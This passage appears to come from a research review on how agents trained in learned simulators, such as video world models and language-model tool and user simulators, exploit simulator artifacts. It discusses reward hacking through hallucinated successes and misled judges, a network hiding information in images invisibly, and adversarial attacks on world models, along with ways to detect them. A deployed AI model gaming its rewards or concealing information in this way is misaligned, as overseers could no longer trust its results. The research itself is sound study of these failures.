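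WoVR also helped in tests on physical robots, with 30 trials per task. On a Franka arm, the average success rate over three tasks was 51.1% for the imitation policy, 64.5% for WMPO and 80.0% for WoVR. On the less precise AgileX Piper arm, the averages were 15.5%, 18.9% and 28.9%. The Franka result is fairly strong evidence that WoVR did better than WMPO overall, although the difference on the drawer task was a single trial. WoVR's lead over WMPO on the Piper was 9 successes in 90 trials, which could be partly luck.

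### HaWMPO and the weight of a doubtful success

In *HaWMPO*, released in September, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep WoVR's video model but add a network that estimates how far each generated clip can be trusted. To train it, they replayed recorded movements in the video model and compared the results with the camera footage on visual features, depth, motion and image quality. The network learned to predict the combined discrepancy using the generated clip, the movements and two reference images. It can therefore score clips during the robot's training, when there is no recording to compare them with.

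The score $H$, from 0 for reliable to 1 for badly hallucinated, reduces the reward:

$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the main setting, even a completely hallucinated success keeps 70% of its reward. GRPO's scaling limits the effect further, because if a group of eight contains only one success, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to its reward, and its score is about 2.47 whether the reward is 1 or 0.7. The penalty matters when a group contains several successes of different reliability. With one reward of 1, one of 0.7 and six of 0, the reliable success scores 1.96 and the less reliable one 1.21, compared with 1.62 each without the penalty.

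Chen and colleagues checked the network against people, who marked 18 of 50 generated clips as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated and one faithful clip chosen at random, the network scores the hallucinated one higher about 94% of the time (this probability is called the AUROC, and 50% is chance). Image quality alone had an AUROC of 31%, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the faithful ones. The 18 clips are direct evidence that hallucination is common in this video model, but they don't give a rate of false success, because a clip can show an object in the wrong position without showing a completed task.

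The effect on policies was small and uneven. Over three LIBERO sets, HaWMPO averaged 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for the same training without the reliability score. It gained 8.0 points on one set and 2.6 on another, but lost 2.4 on the third. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 turned that loss into a gain, but the researchers found this by trying different values on the same tasks. The 60.9% comes from their own re-run of WoVR, which never refreshed the simulator, so it isn't comparable with the 69.5% above. On a humanoid robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and WoVR in 29.

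The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a general trade-off in choosing which imagined experience to use for training. A strict limit discards useful practice, and a loose one admits states the model can't predict.

### WoVR+ and longer tasks

In October, members of the WoVR team extended the method to robots with several cameras and to longer tasks. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that exploration could make the video less reliable. Training adds random noise to the policy's movements so that the policy can discover better ones. Independent noise at every time step makes the arm jitter, which the recordings rarely show. WoVR+ instead applies one random offset to a whole run of movements, which keeps them smooth. On two tasks in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator, this raised the final success rate from 74% to 92% and from 86% to 94%. Smooth exploration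 may also be better for learning in general, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from fewer hallucinations.

In the long task, a physical robot packed a phone into a box, which took about 70 seconds and had four stages, ending with closing the lid. The researchers compared the completion rates that the video model predicted with those in real recordings. When the model generated video from the start of the task, it increasingly overestimated success at the later stages. Its estimates stayed closer to reality when it began each stage from recorded frames. This comparison measures false success directly and shows that long stretches of generated video make it worse.

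WoVR+ therefore starts its rollouts at the beginning of each stage and rewards the completion of that stage alone. Each policy then attempted the whole task 20 times:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Imitation only | 30% |
| Rollouts from the start of the task | 50% |
| Rollouts from one critical moment, as in WoVR | 50% |
| Rollouts from each stage, in proportion to how often the policy reaches it | 20% |
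| Rollouts from each stage, equally often | 75% |

The last two rows use the same short rollouts, rewards and video model. They differ only in how much practice each stage received, yet one scored below the imitation policy and the other far above it. When practice was proportional, the policy completed the last stage in 4 of the 18 trials that reached it. Shorter generated video can't explain the whole improvement, and part of it came from more practice at closing the lid.

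On six other real tasks, training in the video model raised the average success rate from 39.2% to 55.8%. Zhou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.97 between success rates in the video model and on the robot, across six combinations of policy and task. They measured the correlation before any policy had trained in the video model, and it may not hold after such training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also note this limit of learned simulators in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation*.

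### Counting false successes

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured false successes without training a policy on them. In *World Models Dream of Success*, they altered the movements in successful demonstrations, for instance by loosening the grip or releasing an object too early, then carried out the altered movements to see which ones failed. They tested a model that predicts future images and a value for how well the attempt will go. On one LIBERO set, the model gave 79% of 484 verified failures a value above 0.5, and its values barely distinguished failures from successes (AUROC 0.50).

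That test examined the predicted value, which is used to judge outcomes, while a test on a physical arm examined the generated images. Xu and colleagues recorded the arm placing a cup correctly and failing when its movements were altered, then checked which recording the generated video resembled more. A video model trained further only on successful demonstrations generated video closer to the successful recording for 27 of 30 failing sequences. When the training included verified failures, that number fell to 10 for one copy of the model and 12 for another.

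A low rate of false success can be misleading, because a judge that rejects everything never rewards a hallucination but also gives the agent nothing to learn from. On the long LIBERO tasks, the value exceeded 0.5 for only 2.5% of failures, but it also did so for fewer than 1% of successes. Even where Xu and colleagues' repair worked best, the share of genuine successes that the model rejected rose from 31% to 38%.

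*DreamTrue* (2026) had people judge the generated videos, which avoided errors from a learned judge. The videos followed 240 recorded sequences of robot movements from four policies. Earlier video models tended to show failed grasps as completed, mostly for policies that rarely succeeded. A line fitted to those models' results predicts an apparent success rate of about 9% for a policy that never succeeds. *DreamTrue*'s model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

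A video model can predict a robot's success rate accurately and still get its failures wrong. In one example from *WorldFailBench* (2026), a robot fails while putting an object down, whereas the generated video shows it failing earlier, while carrying the object. Both attempts count as failures, but a policy that learned from the video would practise the wrong part of the task.

All these tests used movements that researchers or existing policies had chosen. A policy trained against the video model learns whatever movements earn reward, so its rate of false success could be higher. WoVR's diverging curves suggest that it was, but none of the three training methods has a published count of rewarded rollouts that would have failed outside the video model.

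### Judges that rely on the wrong sign

False successes could occur even with perfect video if the judge had learned to recognise the wrong thing. WoVR's judge is a small image classifier that estimates from a generated frame whether the robot has finished. An estimate of 0.5 or more counts as success, and training ignores the rest of the rollout, so one misleading frame is enough to cause a false success. If a judge had a 1% chance of wrongly detecting success at each of 64 independent checks, it would accept 47% of failed attempts.

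Jiang and colleagues also tried a larger judge that rates progress from 0 to 10 using four consecutive frames. Policies learned faster with it at first but ended up about equally good, and rollouts took three times as long. The comparison measured the policies' success, not how often either judge was wrong.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built small grid games to study the problem, which they call reward confusion. A network learned to score behaviour from comparisons between recorded attempts, and an agent then trained on those scores. In some of the games, the agent carries a glass of water, which ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. The recordings include attempts where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, so still water coincides with success. If the network relies on still water,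 it would also reward an agent that stops in a corner. In other games, 90% of the training levels had the goal in its usual place or a key in its usual colour.

Training on the same recordings sometimes produced a sound judge and sometimes one that relied on the false sign. In a game with a strip of lava, agents trained on the standard judge earned an average return of 8.7 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 12.8. An alternative way of choosing comparisons raised the average to 17.7 and reduced the standard deviation to 2.0. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti attribute most of the difference to how often the judge relied on the false sign. With five runs per method, they describe their statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The position cue resembles the one in CoinRun, but there the reward was correct and the policy learned the substitute. In these games, the reward itself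 depends on the substitute, so a policy can maximize its reward and still fail.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar fault in a judge meant for real robots. The task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The policy trained in a conventional simulator, so the images showed correctly what had happened, and any false reward came from the judge. Robometer, a judge that scores video against a written instruction, often gave high scores to attempts that opened the upper drawer instead. Training against Robometer raised the policy's success rate by 10.2 percentage points and its rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6.

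The usual checks would have missed this because success was rising and Robometer separated successes from failures on the original policy's attempts with an AUROC of 0.85. Most of those failures were easy to recognise because the robot had hardly moved anything. The AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer attempts was 0.54, close to chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises departures from the original policy. An outcome $k$ with original probability $p_k$ and average score $r_k$ ends up with a probability proportional to

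$$p_k\, e^{r_k/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the policy begins with 17% successes, 14% wrong drawers and 69% other failures, that the judge gives the first two an average of 0.6 and the rest 0.1, and that $\beta = 0.5$. Training then produces about 30% successes, 25% wrong drawers and 45% other failures. The wrong drawer doesn't have to outscore the right one. It only has to outscore the failures that it replaces.

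The fault carried over to a physical arm. In 120 trials each, the original policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, policies trained on Robometer 24.2%, and policies trained on the simulator's record 10.0%. Luo and colleagues then had the judge score redrawn images of each simulated attempt, in which every object that the instruction didn't mention was back in its original position. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer 10.8% of the time on the arm. Redrawing the scene is straightforward in a conventional simulator, which stores every object's position, but there is no direct way to do it in a video model that keeps no list of objects.

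## Whether generators' artifacts are subtler and less stable

Learned simulators might be expected to have subtler and less stable artifacts than hand-built ones, partly because a video model keeps no list of objects. That expectation combines several claims, some of which can be true without the others: people may be unable to see an artifact, the same situation may not reproduce it, it may disappear when engineers retrain the simulator, and it may be hard to find and repair.

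### What a person can see

Many errors in learned simulators are easy to see, such as fireballs that vanish in *Doom* or buildings that appear from nowhere in *Minecraft*, while some errors in hand-built simulators are invisible, such as a motor that responds instantly. The best evidence that neural networks can produce artifacts too faint to see comes from image generation.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied CycleGAN, a method for turning one type of picture into another without matched examples. They trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, $F$, turned photographs into maps, and another, $G$, turned maps into photographs. Training favoured outputs that looked genuine and also penalised

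$$\|G(F(x)) - x\|$$

which is the difference between a photograph $x$ and the version that comes back after a round trip through a map. The hope was that each map would have to record what the photograph showed, such as a road or a building.

Many photographs fit the same map, because a map leaves out details such as the colour of a roof. Yet the photographs reconstructed from the maps were nearly identical to the originals. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared, although the map showed that area as plain grey. $F$ had stored the dots in the map as fine-grained variations too faint to see until the researchers increased the contrast.

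To find out how robust the hidden signal was, they added random noise $z$ to the maps and measured how much the reconstructed photographs changed:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\|G(F(x)+z) - G(F(x))\|_1$$

The change was close to its maximum once the noise reached a standard deviation of 3/256, or three steps on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels did little harm, so most of the hidden information was in the finest detail.

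The signal was fragile but consistent. It appeared with nearly every photograph and also when Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on other pictures. They edited a tree onto a field in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. Adding both changes to the original map produced a photograph with both trees. Adding just one of the changes to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree.

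CycleGAN is not a simulator, and the experiment involved no agent, but some hybrid systems use a network to repaint a conventional engine's images. If training included a similar round-trip penalty, the network could hide facts about the simulated scene in the picture, such as the position of a mug behind a box, and a policy could learn to use them. The policy would probably fail with a real camera because its images would lack the hidden signal.

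How likely a policy is to use a faint signal depends on what else it can see. In the earlier example with two input features, an artifact one hundredth as strong as the true feature would supply only 0.01% of the response. A faint signal should therefore have little effect when a more visible one carries the same information, at least in a simple linear policy. It becomes valuable when the information is available nowhere else, as with the dots on the roof.

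Learned simulators can also react to input differences that people would overlook. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who knows a simulator's weights and can change each pixel slightly. One attack makes the simulator predict as if the scene were in a different state. Another leaves the scene recognisable but swaps the effects of actions, so that "stop" might have the effect of "speed up". The attacks affected planning and other systems that relied on the four simulators tested. In a hand-built engine, altering the picture can mislead the agent but can't change the physics, because the engine computes an action's effects from its stored state.

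These attacks required a deliberate search through pixel values, which a policy can't set directly. However, in a learned video simulator each generated frame becomes part of the next input, so the policy's actions influence later frames. It isn't known whether a policy could find such weaknesses through its actions alone, but the *Doom* agent's influence over the fireballs suggests that it might.

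Measures of image quality may not detect the errors that matter. In the tests of HaWMPO described earlier, the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the faithful ones. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in video models extended to predict the readings of touch sensors. Genie Envisioner, a robotics model unrelated to Google DeepMind's Genie 3, scored 0.456 on a standard measure of structural similarity, while Vidar scored 0.278. But robots using Genie Envisioner never managed to insert an HDMI plug, and those using Vidar succeeded 70% of the time. Vidar's predictions were slightly closer on a second measure.

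Jin and colleagues also checked that their robots used the predicted frames. On a bottle-adjusting task, a controller succeeded 66% of the time when it received the true future frames, and 32% or 33% of the time when the frames were removed or shuffled. An error in the generated frames can therefore affect what the robot does, even if the video looks convincing.

### Whether the same situation reproduces the artifact

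Most hand-built simulators can save their full state, so an engineer who sees an agent surfing on a box can return to the moment before, repeat the same actions and watch it happen again.

A learned simulator is also repeatable if the engineer fixes its random draws and feeds it the same inputs. But many draw each outcome at random during training, so the same action can have different results. A video model's state is its recent frames, because it has no separate record of the room. An agent that returns to a kitchen by a different route supplies different frames, and the kitchen may look different or contain different objects.

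How long a generated world stays consistent depends on the model's memory. Dreamer 4's simulator keeps a scene consistent for seconds, while Genie 3 does so for minutes. A mug that the agent puts in a cupboard may therefore still be there a minute later in Genie 3 but have disappeared in Dreamer 4's simulator.

Google DeepMind has tested SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in video games, in worlds generated by Genie 3. Such tests can show whether an agent copes with unfamiliar scenes, but it is harder to tell whether the agent benefits from the generator's errors, because an invented world has no correct original to compare it with. If a door opens without a handle, a researcher has to decide whether that is a mistake or how doors work in that world.

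Artifacts in hand-built simulators are not perfectly stable either. The block that gained energy by hitting a wall would not have gained it with a much shorter time step, and the hide-and-seek ramp went through the wall only at the right angle. These errors recur exactly under the same conditions, but a small change can remove them.

### Retraining and repair

Retraining a learned simulator from a new random start changes all its weights, which may remove errors that came from the accidental values of the old ones. Errors caused by a gap in the recordings are likely to return, because the retrained simulator learns from the same recordings.

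In Singh's audit of a learned simulator for a walking robot, the three simulators he first rebuilt from the fall-free recordings all failed in the same way. Whether a policy learned to walk also depended more on the simulator than on luck in training. Singh trained at least two policies in each of 27 simulators: the original team's released model and 26 copies of it that he had compressed or trained further. In 23 of the simulators, the first two policies both walked or both failed to walk.

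Small changes to a simulator could also change the result. When Singh rounded the released model's weights to 16 bits, policies trained in it still walked, scoring 0.600 and 0.622 for following commands, compared with 0.610 and 0.573 for policies from the original. With weights rounded to 8 bits, the scores fell to about 0.06, slightly below the 0.069 that a robot gets by standing still. This change was obvious in the simulator's one-step error, which more than tripled. Copies of the model trained further at a tenth of the original learning rate still produced walking policies after 80 extra steps but not after 160, even though their short-range predictions were more accurate than the released model's.

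Singh recorded whether policies walked, but did not test whether policies from different copies relied on the same error. The audit therefore shows that a simulator's usefulness can be fragile, but it does not show whether any particular exploit is fragile.

The two kinds of simulator differ most clearly in how they can be repaired. The developers of the *StarCraft II* environment stopped agents from handing their units to the built-in program by changing the rules at the boundary, and Habitat's users could turn off sliding. Singh set four constants in the physics model for his tests, including friction and joint damping, by trying 108 combinations against recordings. His rebuilt simulator, by contrast, has about 1.4 million weights, none of which represents friction.

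Dharna and colleagues nevertheless list learned models alongside game engines as systems that people could "at least in principle" patch. Patching a learned simulator usually means training it on more data, as when WoVR's developers retrained its video model on attempts by the improved policy. This can have side effects, as Singh's further-trained copies show. Patching a hand-built simulator can also be difficult, because agents may find another flaw after the first repair, as they did in hide-and-seek.

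Engineers can sometimes trace a learned simulator's weakness to one component. The simulators that Rathbun and colleagues studied have an encoder, which compresses each image into a code, and a predictor, which computes the next code. If slightly altered images of two different states receive the same code, and an action has different results in those states, the predictor gives the same answer for both and must be wrong about at least one, however well engineers train it. Rathbun and colleagues concluded that the encoder needs to be robust, and found that training it on altered images significantly reduced the effect of their attacks. This remedy addresses small changes to images, but it would not teach a simulator about falls that are missing from its recordings.

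### Whether instability protects the agent

An artifact that works only some of the time earns less reward, so training is less likely to favour it. Suppose an agent earns 5 by walking around a wall, while trying to walk through it earns 10 when the simulator allows it and nothing otherwise. The shortcut earns more on average only if it works more than half the time. Ha and Schmidhuber relied on a similar effect when they made their *Doom* simulator more random.

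The protection depends on how well the agent does without the artifact. A weak policy that almost never finds the way around would still gain from a shortcut that works 10% of the time, earning an average of 1. In the video-based training methods described earlier, a single success in a group of eight receives a large positive score. The same movements usually fail in other attempts and receive negative scores, but training can still favor them if every alternative fails more often.

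Retries also weaken the protection. In a hypothetical generated room, a chair blocks the way, and the simulator loses track of objects out of view. If the chair has a 30% chance of being gone each time the agent looks away and back, an agent that tries up to five times has an 83% chance of clearing the path. The agent can't predict whether any one try will work, but the chair disappears often enough over several tries that a policy could learn to use this. Such inconsistencies are well documented, but an agent exploiting them in this way is not.

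An artifact also needs to last only long enough to earn the reward. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic oscillator without capacitors, the parts that usually set its frequency. The score rewarded a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but its output fluctuated rapidly. It had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. Those signals were stable enough during the two milliseconds when the system sampled the output, and the score did not reflect what happened afterwards.

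A generator may also leave the same trace in every world it makes. Independently written engines are likely to have different bugs, so an agent trained in several of them would gain less from any one bug. A thousand worlds from one generator may differ in layout and lighting but share the same errors, like the randomised simulators that all contain the same unphysical force. CycleGAN's hidden signal appeared in nearly every image, which supports the idea that a generator's traces are consistent, and software that detects generated images relies on similar regularities.

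The risk from a trace depends on how it varies. A trace that is identical in every frame can't predict reward, although a policy may still do badly when it disappears, as agents trained on plain black backgrounds did when the colour changed. A trace that varies with the scene can act as a cue. CycleGAN's signal varied in this way because it encoded what the photograph contained. Training on varied worlds removes a cue only if what the cue predicts changes from world to world, and in worlds made by a single generator it may predict the same thing everywhere. This argument has not been tested on agents.

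### Worlds simulated by language models

Many agents now work with software instead of a physical environment. They read emails, book flights or edit calendars by calling tools, which are programs that accept a structured request and return a reply. Developers can have a language model write the replies instead of building the tools.

In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a description of the tools, the expected reply format, the conversation so far and one example of a completed task. In one case, an agent requested a customer's details, which weren't in the example. The model made up a complete record, with an address, a date of birth and a credit card. Every detail was plausible, and the agent could not have told from the reply that no such record existed.

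Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how accurately language models simulate tools. They collected 400 tool calls from 167 software environments and ran the real code to find the correct reply and the correct changes to the stored data. Seven language models then predicted both. The table shows the percentage of predictions that two of them, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, got exactly right.

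| Items the call changes | GPT-5.4, reply | GPT-5.4, stored data | GLM-5, reply | GLM-5, stored data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 71 | 100 | 77 | 100 |
| 1 to 2 | 80 | 40 | 94 | 44 |
| 3 to 6 | 75 | 17.5 | 81.5 | 14 |
| 7 to 12 | 74 | 26 | 70 | 28 |

The models usually wrote the right reply but failed to update the data correctly. For example, cancelling an order might also require a refund, a change to the stock count and a log entry. If a simulator writes "order cancelled" but doesn't update the stock count, the agent can't see the error at the time. For four of the seven models, the reply was exactly right in 50% to 64% of calls that involved at least three changes and left the stored data wrong. This is the clearest measurement of subtle artifacts in a learned simulator.

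The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the models received the complete stored data and the tool's source code before each call. A simulator that has only the conversation must also work out the current data from earlier replies, so its mistakes can build up. The test was harsh in other respects, because it required an exact match even for values no model could predict, such as the time the program ran, and the models answered without extended reasoning. The slight recovery for calls with 7 to 12 changes came mostly from calls that repeat one simple change many times.

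Liu, Hui and colleagues also trained a small model with about 4 billion weights specifically to simulate tools. It predicted the stored data correctly in 45.3% of cases, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven larger models. Like them, it was almost always wrong when a call changed five or more items.

Like other learned simulators, language-model simulators are weak in unfamiliar situations. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) uses the term "hallucination drift" for cases where an agent reaches situations absent from the simulator's training data and the simulator's replies diverge from those of any real system.

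Hand-written software environments have artifacts too, but many are easy to state. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the mismatches between simulation and reality into observations, actions, the environment's responses and rewards. For instance, training environments may offer only clearly distinct tools, never time out, or ignore the cost of a call. In the paper's measured example, GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when users wrote in Chinese instead of English, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often chose the right tool but filled in its fields in Chinese when the tool expected English. An English-only test would miss these errors every time, and a developer could correct it by adding other languages.

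### Simulated users

Developers of customer-service agents often have a language model play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 language-model simulators on a customer-service benchmark. The simulated users created an "easy mode" that raised the agents' success rates. They also gave uniformly positive feedback, whereas real people expressed dissatisfaction when it was warranted. A bias that many simulators share is a stable artifact, even though each conversation is different.

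Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a more mixed pattern on retail tasks from the same benchmark, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. An agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. The simulations represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least accurately.

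These two studies evaluated agents that had already been trained. An agent trained on simulated customers might learn habits that please them, such as closing a conversation early because they rarely complain, but neither study measured this.

Some researchers doubt that such inaccuracies matter much for training. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) argues that if a simulated weather tool reports light rain in Seattle on a dry day, the agent can still learn to choose the right tool, enter the right city and date, and read the answer. The paper also cites ZeroSearch, which trained search agents on simulated search results. Agents trained with a 7-billion-parameter simulator did about as well as those trained with real search, and agents trained with a 14-billion-parameter simulator did better.

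The argument is strongest for facts that the agent looks up each time, such as the weather in Seattle, because the policy doesn't have to memorize them. It is weaker for the rules of the environment. If a simulated booking tool accepts a date in any format, or a simulated shop refunds orders without a receipt, the agent can learn a procedure that the real system will reject.

### The same agent in both kinds of simulator

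Researchers could test the claim directly by training the same agent in a hand-built simulator and a learned one, moving it to a third setting, and comparing how much it relied on each simulator's artifacts. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest ones compare only the agents' final scores.

Li and colleagues trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on office tasks such as scheduling meetings. It first learned from written examples and then from reinforcement learning, either in the benchmark's own coded environment or in one simulated by OpenAI's o4-mini. They tested it on harder tasks that involved two or three applications:

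| Training | Success, two applications (%) | Success, three applications (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Written examples only | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Followed by the coded environment | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Followed by the simulated environment | 64.7 | 34.5 |

The simulated environment did better by 3.9 and 5.9 points. Li and colleagues suggest a reason based on one example. When the agent made a mistake, the coded environment returned a brief, fixed error message, while the language model explained the problem, such as a meeting that overlapped with a lunch break. The explanation is an artifact, because the real tool doesn't provide it, but it seems to have helped the agent learn. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* interprets the result as a sign that simulated environments may give more consistent training signals than real ones, the opposite of what the instability claim predicts.

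The evidence does not fully support that interpretation. The o4-mini model also decided whether the agent had succeeded, so the two training runs differed in rewards as well as replies. The coded environment also served as the test, which would not have penalized an agent trained there for relying on its quirks. The result shows that the simulated environment's artifacts did not outweigh its benefits on these tasks, but it is weak evidence about which environment had more artifacts.

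*Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025) compares two policies on a physical robot arm, one trained in a neural simulator and the other in a conventional physics simulator. Each policy moved the arm to 50 target positions. The policy from the neural simulator stopped 1.9 millimetres from the target on average, and the one from the conventional simulator 4.6 millimetres. The gap of 2.7 millimetres is about one standard deviation of the conventional policy's error across targets. Over 50 targets, a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but different training runs might have produced a different one. The test also involved only reaching for points in empty space, with none of the collisions and grasps where exploits usually appear.

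## Finding artifacts and stopping agents from relying on them

Before moving a policy onto a robot, an engineer needs to know whether the policy relies on a simulator artifact. Tests can answer part of that question, and changes to training can make reliance less likely.

### Hiding part of the observation

Masking means covering part of what the agent sees and measuring how much its return changes. The tester needs to suspect a particular artifact and have a way to hide it, but doesn't need a robot. Masking can reveal observation artifacts, such as the scoreboard that Song and colleagues blacked out in Sonic.

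Masking a feature after training shows whether this particular policy depends on it, while masking it throughout training shows how well an agent can do without it. In the earlier example with two input features, blanking the artifact after training cuts the action from 10 to 1, but an agent that never saw the artifact would have learned the correct action from the true feature.

Masking one cue at a time can miss cues that duplicate each other. Suppose a Sonic agent jumps whenever either the timer or a cloud indicates a gap. If an engineer covers only one, the agent can still use the other, and its score doesn't drop. With 20 suspected cues, the engineer would have to test all 190 pairs to rule this out, and could still miss a set of three interchangeable cues.

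The test can also raise a false alarm, because a black rectangle is unfamiliar and may disrupt a policy that never relied on the feature beneath it. A better mask replaces the feature with its value from another moment, such as a timer reading from a different attempt. The picture still looks normal, but the timer no longer tracks the agent's position. Luo and colleagues did something similar in 2026 when they redrew a robot's surroundings with irrelevant objects back in place before a judge scored the attempt.

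Masking doesn't reveal false physics, which works however the scene looks.

### Running the policy in a second simulator

A policy that depends on one engine's errors should do worse in an engine with different errors. Testing for this requires a second simulator with independent code and approximations, and an interface that keeps the policy's observations and actions the same. Unlike masking, this test can expose an exploit that nobody suspected. For example, a gait that works only because of how one engine separates overlapping bodies will probably fail in another.

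A lower score in the second simulator doesn't prove an exploit, because that simulator may be harder. Running a trusted controller, one that already works on the real machine, in both simulators helps separate the two explanations. Singh checked his physics model in this way before using it to audit the learned simulators for a walking robot. Suppose the new policy's success rate falls from 95% to 40%, while the trusted controller's falls from 90% to 85%. About 5 points of the new policy's drop are shared with the trusted controller, and the other 50 are specific to the new policy. Those 50 points could still come from a policy that is fragile in general rather than from an exploit.

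Testing a policy in a second simulator doesn't reveal errors that both simulators share. For example, a policy that needs motors to respond instantly may pass in several simulators if none of them models motor delay. Learned simulators trained on the same recordings are also likely to be wrong in the same unrecorded situations.

### Comparing simulated and real rankings

Kadian and colleagues tested the Habitat simulator, rather than any single agent, by comparing nine navigation agents in simulation and on a robot. This method requires several policies and enough real trials to rank them. It can reveal simulator errors that help some policies more than others, such as wall sliding, but it can't reveal errors that raise every score equally. It also doesn't identify the cause of a mismatch between simulated and real results.

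Wang and colleagues warn that a simulator may rank existing policies well and still be unsafe to train in. An engineer can partly guard against this by saving copies of a policy at several stages of training and running each copy on the robot. If the simulated score keeps rising after the real one has stalled, as in WoVR's training curves, the later gains are suspect. However, some of the copies may still be clumsy enough to damage the robot.

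### Learning blind spots from corrections

A person who watches the agent in its target setting can spot mistakes without knowing anything about the simulator. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way to generalise from a limited number of such observations. Their example is a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. An agent trained there has no feature for "ambulance", so it can't tell a road with an ambulance from a road without one, and it keeps driving when it should pull over.

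They call a state, as the agent perceives it, a blind spot if the agent's chosen action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks that way to the agent. One unacceptable action therefore proves that the state is a blind spot, but no number of acceptable ones can prove that it is safe. If one in 20 of the real situations that look the same to the agent is dangerous, an observer who sees 20 of them at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of the dangerous ones.

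The method has four steps:

1. A supervisor watches the agent and intervenes when it chooses an unacceptable action, or else performs the task while the agent records where its own choice would have differed.
2. An algorithm estimates how reliable the labels are and combines the conflicting ones for each state.
3. A classifier learns to predict blind spots in states that the supervisor never saw. Because blind spots are rare, the training repeats the known examples more often and then corrects the predicted probabilities.
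4. When the agent enters a state that the classifier flags, it asks for help before acting.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method in two simple games. One was a version of *Flappy Bird* in which an agent learned to fly high between pipes. In the target version, some pipes were copper, a difference the agent couldn't see, and flying high near them lost the agent 100 points. The table gives results with a lenient supervisor, who objected only to serious mistakes.

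| How the agent learned when to ask for help | Average reward | Share of steps on which it asked |
|---|---:|---:|
| It never asked | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, with a review of each difference | −373 | 5% |
| Demonstrations alone | −186 | 23% |
| Corrections | −125 | 14% |
| It always asked | 13 | 100% |

Corrections worked best because they showed the states that the agent's own habits led to. An expert approaches a copper pipe at a low height, so it never demonstrates what happens to a bird that is too high. The reviewed demonstrations did worse than no help at all. The review correctly marked the agent's early departures from the expert as acceptable, but the agent then flew on into danger without asking for help. Without the review, the agent treated every difference from the expert as a blind spot, and this extra caution protected it.

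The method needs a person who can recognise a bad action and stop it in time, which is harder with a fast robot arm than with a slow vehicle. It can flag any failure the supervisor notices, whatever the cause, but it doesn't identify the artifact responsible. It also assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. An agent without an ambulance feature might still learn to ask for help near large vehicles, but no classifier could help if ambulances looked exactly like ordinary cars to the agent.

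The evidence is old and limited. The supervisor was a program that had learned the target game, not a person, and even with corrections the agent earned far less reward than it did by always asking. In the other game, a modified version of *Catcher*, the classifier did much better with feedback on randomly chosen states than with corrections, but a person supervising a robot can't choose states at random.

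### Keeping imagined rollouts short

A learned simulator's errors accumulate over a rollout, so one remedy is to end each rollout early. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, built a widely used version called model-based policy optimisation (MBPO):

1. The agent acts in the target setting, and the system stores every step.
2. The system trains several networks on the stored steps. Each network predicts a probability distribution over the next state and reward.
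3. The system picks stored states at random and runs the current policy from each of them for $k$ steps in the learned simulator. At each step, it chooses one of the networks at random to make the prediction.
4. The policy learns from the simulated steps, with 20 to 40 updates for every real step.

A task that lasts 1,000 steps therefore doesn't need a rollout of 1,000 steps, because the stored states include situations from late in an attempt and the simulator only has to continue briefly from each. Switching networks at random also makes it harder for the policy to depend on any one network's mistakes.

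Janner and colleagues worked out how $k$ affects the risk. They prove that the real return is at least the return from these branched rollouts minus a correction, which simplifies to

$$C_k = 2r_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{k\,\epsilon_m}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

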